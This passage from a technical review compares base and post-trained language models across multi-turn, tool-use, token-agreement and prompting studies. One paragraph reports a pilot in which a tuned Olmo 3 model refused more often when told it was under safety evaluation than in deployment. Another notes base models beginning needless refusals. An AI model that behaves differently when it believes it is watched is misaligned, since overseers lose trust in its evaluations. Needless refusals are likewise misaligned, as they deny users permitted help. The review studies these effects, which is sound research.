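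Models also commonly struggle when a user reveals a request bit by bit. For example, someone might ask for the total price of a book order, then give the quantities and prices over several messages. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated such conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. On average, the models performed 39% worse than when they received the full request at once. They became much less reliable but only somewhat less able, and those that went wrong early did not recover.

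Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute that reading in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the models can do the tasks but misunderstand what the user wants, and report that a method aimed at this problem greatly reduced the loss. The gains from two-turn examples would fit a similar account of base models, in which Llama-3.1-8B could answer many follow-ups better once the prompt made clear that a second question can refer to the first.

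These headline results show that an assistant's high score on MT-Bench's follow-ups is a modest standard, although none of them compares base models with their tuned versions. A prompted base model could reach that standard and still do worse than a tuned assistant in a longer conversation.

### Tool use, where tuning sometimes hurt

Wang and colleagues did include base models, and their results suggest the opposite. Their benchmark, MINT, has 586 tasks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and a simulated household. In each turn, the model either writes Python code, which the software runs, or proposes a solution. The model can propose two solutions, and if the first is wrong, the simulated user tells it only that. Known answers and existing task measures determine success, so no LLM judge grades the style of the replies.

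The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved with one turn and with up to five. CodeLLaMA and Lemur are versions of Llama 2 with further pretraining on code.

| Base model | Base, one turn | Tuned, one turn | Base, five turns | Tuned, five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 7.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.2 | 4.1 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Llama-2-70B | 1.9 | 4.3 | 26.4 | 17.9 |
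| CodeLLaMA-7B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| CodeLLaMA-13B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 18.4 | 14.5 |
| CodeLLaMA-34B | 0.2 | 2.6 | 28.2 | 17.1 |
| Lemur-70B | 1.0 | 3.8 | 26.3 | 37.0 |

No base model beats its tuned version after one turn, but after five turns the base model leads in five of the seven pairs. The one-turn scores are low by design, since the researchers kept only tasks that GPT-3.5 could not finish within two turns. Even so, anyone who compared these models after one turn would pick the wrong one in most cases, this time by missing the base model's advantage.

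Formatting may explain part of the tuned models' deficit. Wang and colleagues note that some models, including the tuned CodeLLaMA-13B and 34B, did not always produce output the software could read. They do not note this problem for either version of Llama-2-70B, and the 8.5-point difference between those versions is about three and a half times its standard error.

The content of the tuning data probably matters too. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on ShareGPT's multi-turn conversations helped both Lemur and Vicuna-7B. Vicuna-7B solved 12.6% of the tasks, compared with 9.7% for its base model. But Vicuna-13B, tuned on similar conversations, solved only 8.4%, compared with 14.5% for its base model, and the researchers attribute this drop to flaws in the same data.

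MINT and MT-Bench test different things after the first turn. In MINT, the goal stays the same, and the model continues an alternating record of code and output, which resembles the documents a base model saw in pretraining. MINT's prompt also includes worked examples. An MT-Bench follow-up changes the request, and the URIAL prompt has no example of this. The tuned models also differ in quality. Llama-2-70B-chat, which scores lower than its base model in MINT, has the smallest second-turn lead of the nine tuned models on MT-Bench.

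## What equal or unequal scores say about pretraining and post-training

Equal scores show only that the judge rated the answers alike. To conclude that the models behave alike, we also need evidence about what the test left out. Attributing that behaviour to pretraining requires further evidence about what the base model had already been trained on.

### From scores to behaviour, and from behaviour to pretraining

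Equal scores show that two models behave alike only if the test covers that behaviour. Single-turn tests leave out follow-up requests and usually don't measure how much a model's answers vary when the same question is repeated. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, measured this variation by drawing five answers per question from versions of Llama-2-7B. To compare two answers, they divided the number of distinct words found in both by the number found in either, ignoring word endings and very common words. Two answers with 60 such words each, 30 of them shared, have a similarity of 30/90, or 0.33.

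On 50 open-ended questions, the average similarity was 0.11 for the bare base model, 0.24 with URIAL and 0.34 for Llama-2-7B-chat, so the chat model varied its wording least. On a set of controversial questions, the chat model more often presented both sides in one answer. The bare base model mostly answered yes or no, and its answer changed more from sample to sample.

Two models can react to the same cue in opposite ways. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares the base and tuned versions of Olmo 3 7B on the same 20 items with the same prompts and settings. The base model refused 10.7 percentage points less often when the prompt described a safety evaluation than when it described real deployment. Post-training raised refusals by 33.6 points in the evaluation setting but only 18.6 in deployment, so the tuned model refused more often in the evaluation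 setting. This was a small pilot, and the base model had no URIAL prompt, but it shows why an average refusal rate is not enough to establish similar behaviour.

Even if two models behave alike, we can't attribute the behaviour to pretraining without knowing what was in the training data. Some base models have seen instruction data, and others may have picked up an assistant's manner from chatbot answers posted online. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' output. It treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a cleaner example. A base model that learned from chatbot answers did so during pretraining, but those answers were shaped by another model's post-training.

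The prompt may also contribute to a base model's scores. URIAL's examples don't cover most test topics, so a correct fact about volcanoes must come from the base model's weights, whereas a friendly greeting could come straight from the prompt. Equal accuracy scores are therefore better evidence for the role of pretraining than equal engagement scores are.

### How often the two models choose the same token

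Lin and colleagues looked for evidence in the individual tokens of answers. They had a tuned model answer a question, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the tuned model's answer up to that point, then checked how highly the base model ranked the tuned model's next token.

Across 1,000 prompts, the token that Llama-2-7B's chat version chose was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. At those rates, about 45 tokens in a 200-token answer would differ from the base model's first choice, and about 16 of those would fall outside its top three. Two other 7B pairs, Llama-2 with Vicuna and Mistral with Mistral-7B-Instruct, had similarly few tokens outside the top three.

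The tokens on which the base and tuned models differed were often related to style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". Facts mostly appeared at positions where the models agreed. In an answer that named the Chihuahua, the base model's top-ranked tokens included the breed's name and details of its weight and length. This is good evidence that much of the tuned model's knowledge comes from pretraining.

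Lin and colleagues started from the tuned model's own text because a fair comparison of one word choice requires giving both models the same context. If one model opens with "Thank you" and the other with "The", their fifth words belong to different sentences, so comparing those words reveals little.

This method also helps the base model. Whenever it would have chosen a different token, the researchers used the tuned model's token instead, so it never had to continue from its own mistakes. The 77.7% is the rate of agreement under constant correction, not the share of the answer the base model would write by itself. If the models agreed at that rate independently at every position, the base model would have an 8% chance of writing the same first ten tokens. The real chance is probably lower, since Lin and colleagues found the largest differences near the start.

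Counting tokens also gives every token the same weight. "Cannot" is one token, but it can turn help into a refusal. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, compare the problem to chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but the other 5% could be very hard to find and correct.

It would help to know how often two unrelated base models agree under the same test, because much of English is easy to predict. Any competent model will predict "of" after "a wide range", for example. The agreement above that baseline would be more interesting than the total.

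### Learning to answer without seeing questions

Hewitt and colleagues tested how little training a base model needs before it follows instructions. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned models on the answers from LIMA's training data without the questions. These models could learn what a good answer looks like, but not which answer belongs to which question.

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval against the same base model fine-tuned on LIMA's complete question-and-answer pairs. The researchers also tried training on a single narrow task, and using a set of hand-written rules without changing the model's weights.

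| Change to the base model | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA's answers only | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Fine-tuned on school mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Fine-tuned on poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Fine-tuned on recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Fine-tuned on short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Fine-tuned on chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules | 24.4% | not reported |

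Models trained only on answers performed almost as well as those trained on complete question-answer pairs, so the connection between a question and its answer must largely have come from pretraining. Answers that repeat the question do not explain this result, since approximately removing such repetition from the data left OLMo-7B's win rate almost unchanged at 43.3%.

Hewitt and colleagues then measured how often a model gives an instruction's own answer a higher probability than the answer to some other instruction. The base Llama-2-7B did so in 80.4% of cases and the fine-tuned version in 77.4%. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. The base models already usually ranked suitable answers above unsuitable ones, but presumably gave still higher probabilities to text that was not an answer, such as another question.

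A harder ranking task gave a different result. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers from RewardBench, a test for reward models, and checks which answer a model assigns the higher probability. At every size, the tuned Qwen2.5 model agreed with the reference preferences more than its base model did, although the uncertainty intervals overlapped for the two smallest sizes. At 7 billion parameters, one measure of agreement was 0.35 for the tuned model and 0.20 for the base model. So a base model may match its tuned version at recognising a relevant answer but be worse at telling a good answer from a poor one.

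The three hand-written rules show how small a useful change can be. For every possible next token *w*, Hewitt and colleagues multiplied the base model's probability by a probability from the rules and rescaled the results:

*p*(*w*) = *p*_base(*w*) · *p*_rules(*w*) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. One rule slowly raises the chance of ending the answer, another penalises repeated tokens, and the third changes the probabilities of 15 fixed words. Suppose the base model gives "I" a probability of 50% and "Sure" 10%, and the rules make "I" 20 times less likely relative to "Sure". "Sure" then becomes four times as likely as "I". Hewitt and colleagues lowered "I" because their base models often used it to begin a needless refusal.

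Removing any one rule cut the win rate to between 10.4% and 16.3%. Even with all three rules, the win rate was 24.4%, far from parity, and the researchers say that only one of the three sample answers they print is really good. The tuned model they compared against had been trained on only about 1,000 examples, so the experiment supports a claim about basic instruction following, not about all of Meta's post-training. The OLMo result is stronger evidence for pretraining because OLMo's developers did not intentionally include instruction data.

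### Prompting a base model to write the tuned model's answer

Lake and colleagues tried to make a base model match the content of its tuned version's answers, which is a stricter target than an equal score. Their most successful prompt included the tuned model's answers to similar questions, each with a summary, followed by a GPT-4 summary of the tuned model's answer to the test question.

With this prompt, the closest of five answers from Llama-2-7B had an average similarity of 0.33 to the chat model's answer on the open-ended questions, compared with 0.34 among the chat model's own answers. On the controversial questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. Lake and colleagues conclude that a base model can reproduce a tuned model's behaviour without fine-tuning.

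The result shows only that the base model can write an assistant's answer when the prompt supplies an outline. The summary gave the model points to cover, which a user's question does not do, so the model might not choose the same points unaided. The comparison also pits the best of five prompted answers against an average over pairs of tuned ones, so the model may not write such answers reliably.

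With ordinary URIAL, which lacks the summaries, the base model scored lower than the chat model. Lake and colleagues used the same grading form as Lin and colleagues, with a newer version of GPT-4 as the judge. On the 50 open-ended questions, the chat model scored higher than Llama-2-7B with URIAL on all five aspects, including helpfulness (4.94 against 4.34) and depth (4.72 against 3.46). The chat model's answers were also about twice as long, at 552 words against 261.

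Lin and colleagues had found the prompted model slightly ahead of the same chat model on helpfulness. Different questions and a different judge may explain the reversal. Lake and colleagues also appear to have run the chat model without Meta's system prompt, a prompt that had lowered the model's scores in other tests.

### How a prompt and fine-tuning change the probabilities

Zhao and colleagues measured how much URIAL and fine-tuning each change Mistral-7B-v0.2's predictions. They fed 25 SkillMix answers to the models one token at a time and compared the next-token probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If two models give a token probabilities *p* and *q*, the KL divergence is the sum of *p* · ln(*p*/*q*) over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the models give every token the same probability.

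URIAL changed the model's predictions substantially for the first few tokens, but the divergence then quickly fell to about zero. This is probably because the opening of an answer shows the model what kind of text to continue, so the prompt adds little after that. Fine-tuning had a larger effect on average, and it persisted through the answer. Even fine-tuning on three examples changed the model's predictions more than URIAL did, and fine-tuning on 4,000 changed them more still.

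This is consistent with the high agreement that Lin and colleagues found, because a token can keep its rank while its probability changes. Suppose a base model gives the likeliest token 60% and one alternative 40%, and a fine-tuned model gives them 95% and 5%. The divergence is 0.33. Both models write the same token at a temperature of 0, but at a temperature of 1 the base model picks the alternative eight times as often. This difference could help explain why Zhao and colleagues found fine-tuned models more robust to changes in the settings.

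The divergence figures need some caution. The model fine-tuned on all of SkillMix had presumably trained on the 25 test answers, though this cannot explain why the effect persisted in the model fine-tuned on three examples. More importantly, a larger divergence from the base model is not necessarily an improvement, since a model that produced nonsense would diverge even further.

### Better prompts and equal amounts of data

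A fixed three-example prompt may understate what prompting can do, so Zhao and colleagues also tried longer ones. With random SkillMix examples, first-turn MT-Bench scores rose up to about 10 to 30 examples and then levelled off. Llama-3.1-8B can take in far longer prompts, but its scores fell slightly beyond 100 examples. Adding more examples alone did not close the gap with the official tuned versions.

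A search for especially good examples added each of 100 candidates to the URIAL prompt in turn, used GPT-4 Turbo to grade the resulting answers on MT-Bench, and kept the best before looking for another. Most of Llama-3.1-8B's gain came from the first added example, which raised its first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.61. Two more brought it to 7.81, still short of the tuned version's 8.27. Mistral-7B-v0.2 rose from 7.00 to 7.52 with one example but gained nothing from two more.

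On AlpacaEval 2.0, which was not used in the search, the three added examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate only from 7.3% to 8.2%. Ten random SkillMix examples had reached 15.1%. A fairer search would select examples using one set of questions and report the score on another.

An official tuned model also has different weights from a prompted base model and has learned from far more data than the prompt contains. Zhao and colleagues separated these two differences by using the same number of SkillMix examples for prompting and for fine-tuning.

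On the first turn, prompting and fine-tuning gave Mistral-7B-v0.2 almost identical scores with up to 50 examples. Llama-3.1-8B scored higher with prompting when given 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompted score. Data quality mattered too, as examples from Evol-Instruct, another public dataset, gave worse results than those from SkillMix with either method.

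These results suggest that part of the near-tie is real. For a single reply, prompting a base model with a few examples can work about as well as fine-tuning it on the same examples. Much of an official assistant's first-turn advantage may therefore come from the amount and kind of data used in post-training, rather than from changing the weights as such. On follow-up turns, however, fine-tuning was clearly better than prompting.

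### Skills that keep improving after the style is right

If post-training only taught a format, performance should level off once a model had learned that format. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx tested this by fine-tuning Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Accuracy kept rising, roughly as the power law *D*^(1/*b*), where *D* is the number of examples and *b* depends on the model and task. If *b* were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6.

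GPT-4o also sorted the Llama 3 models' errors by type. Formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. Someone who read a few answers at that point might think training was complete, because the answers already looked right.

The same researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's general conversations and another on examples of the task being tested, using about 1,000 examples for each. GPT-4o then compared the two models' answers using LIMA's comparison prompt.

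| Test | Accuracy, LIMA examples | Accuracy, task examples | Judge preferred LIMA version | Judge preferred task version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was right less than a third as often as the other. It probably favored the fuller, chattier answers that models learn from LIMA's examples. On multi-step questions, however, it chose the more accurate model. Both models had the same pretraining and about the same amount of further training, but their accuracy in mathematics differed by 32 points.

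It is harder to tell whether the extra examples taught Llama-3-8B new reasoning. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned to apply reasoning it already had. The short program that brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on the same mathematics test suggests that some base models can do much of this reasoning with very little help, though Olmo 3 32B is four times as large as Llama-3-8B and had different training data.

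Post-training can also improve how well a model uses the prompt. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) tested base and tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen on detecting illicit promotion, with 32 labelled examples in the prompt. The tuned version classified texts more accurately in all three families. Some of this advantage came from keeping to the requested labels rather than from better judgment. But a tuned model may still get more out of the same examples, so a prompt is not simply a substitute for tuning.

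### When a gap reflects a failed prompt

A low score for a base model can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the prompt did not bring it out. For example, Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's training data ends. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions and 12% of the multi-step ones. After training on unrelated questions that contained no facts from after that date, it answered 32% and 27%.

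That training could not have taught the model the news. It probably helped the model use related knowledge, make a sensible guess, or give its answer in the right form. A researcher who saw only the base model's 8% would have underestimated what its weights could support.

The format of a test can determine which model appears to know more. Sharma and colleagues found that base models were generally better than tuned ones at completing sentences from scientific papers. By contrast, *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests knowledge of real-world statistical distributions, reports that tuned models equalled or beat their base models in every family tested. All the models did poorly on that test, so the differences are hard to interpret, and the two studies cover different subjects. Still, the contrast is a reason not to infer a loss or gain of knowledge from one format.

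Vergara-Browne and colleagues use their program lengths to make "the ability was already there" more precise. They define the complexity of a task *T* at performance *δ*, given a model with weights *θ*, as

*C*(*T*_δ | *θ*) = the length of the shortest program that uses *θ* and scores at least *δ* on *T*.

If a 4-kilobyte prompt reaches 70% on a test, the complexity at 70% is at most about 4 kilobytes. If the prompt reaches only 40%, a better one of the same length may still exist. No general method can find the shortest program, so failing to find a prompt that works doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

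Under this definition, what matters is how much information it takes to reach an ability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that pretraining made strong performance reachable on their tasks, but sometimes only with programs of megabytes or gigabytes. Post-training made the same performance reachable with programs several orders of magnitude shorter. A whole skill might fit in a gigabyte of new weights, but hardly in a few kilobytes of prompt. The researchers do not set a length at which drawing out an ability becomes teaching it, because they see no principled way to choose one.

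This account fits both the nearly equal scores and the unequal ones. Post-training can be very useful even when it adds little knowledge, because it lets a user get with one sentence what would otherwise take a long search for the right prompt or more training.

### A comparison that could separate the explanations

A researcher could test these explanations together on Olmo 3 7B, whose training data AI2 publishes. The comparison would include the base model before and after mid-training, a copy of the mid-trained model fine-tuned on 1,000 task examples, and AI2's official assistant.

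Every model would receive the same three kinds of prompt: the bare layout, URIAL with two-turn examples, and the best prompt from a search. The search would draw on the same 1,000 examples as the fine-tuning, use separate practice questions, and run once for each model. The researcher would generate several replies from every model at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1, with and without a repetition penalty.

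The tasks would include new mathematics problems and formatting rules that the assistant had not practised, each with a follow-up that changes one condition. A program would check the answers to these. For everyday requests, an LLM judge would compare each pair of answers in both orders, first as written and then after an editor had put them into the same plain style.

Showing that two models tie takes many problems. Suppose the researcher treats a difference of up to 5 percentage points as unimportant. If accuracies are near 50% and errors are independent, the test would need about 770 problems for the 95% confidence interval to stay within that limit, even if the observed difference were zero. It would need about 2,100 for an 80% chance of confirming a true tie.

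The following scores are invented to show how such a comparison would work. Each is the percentage of checkable tasks solved at temperature 0.

| Model | Bare layout | URIAL with two-turn examples | Best prompt from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, before mid-training | 20 | 38 | 50 |
| Base, after mid-training | 31 | 47 | 59 |
| The same base, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples | 60 | 59 | 64 |
| Official assistant | 70 | 67 | 72 |

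The usual comparison, between the later base model with URIAL and the assistant without it, shows a gap of 23 points. Using the best prompt for each reduces the gap to 13, so 10 points came from the choice of prompts. Fine-tuning the base model on the 1,000 examples closes another 5 points, which no prompt found in the search could do. The remaining 8 points are the assistant's advantage from the rest of its post-training. They could reflect new skills or easier access to existing ones. Fine-tuning the base model on progressively more data would show how much data it takes to close the remaining gap.

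The two base models differ by 9 points with their best prompts, and mid-training as a whole accounts for that difference. AI2 or another developer would have to repeat mid-training without the instruction data to find out how much that data contributed.

If the judge nevertheless rated the later base model and the assistant equal on everyday requests, and the tie remained after the answers were rewritten in plain style, those requests probably did not require the skills behind the 13-point gap. If the assistant led only at a temperature of 1, its advantage would come from more reliable sampling. If it led only on follow-ups, even when both models continued from the same first answer, its advantage would come from better handling of conversation.
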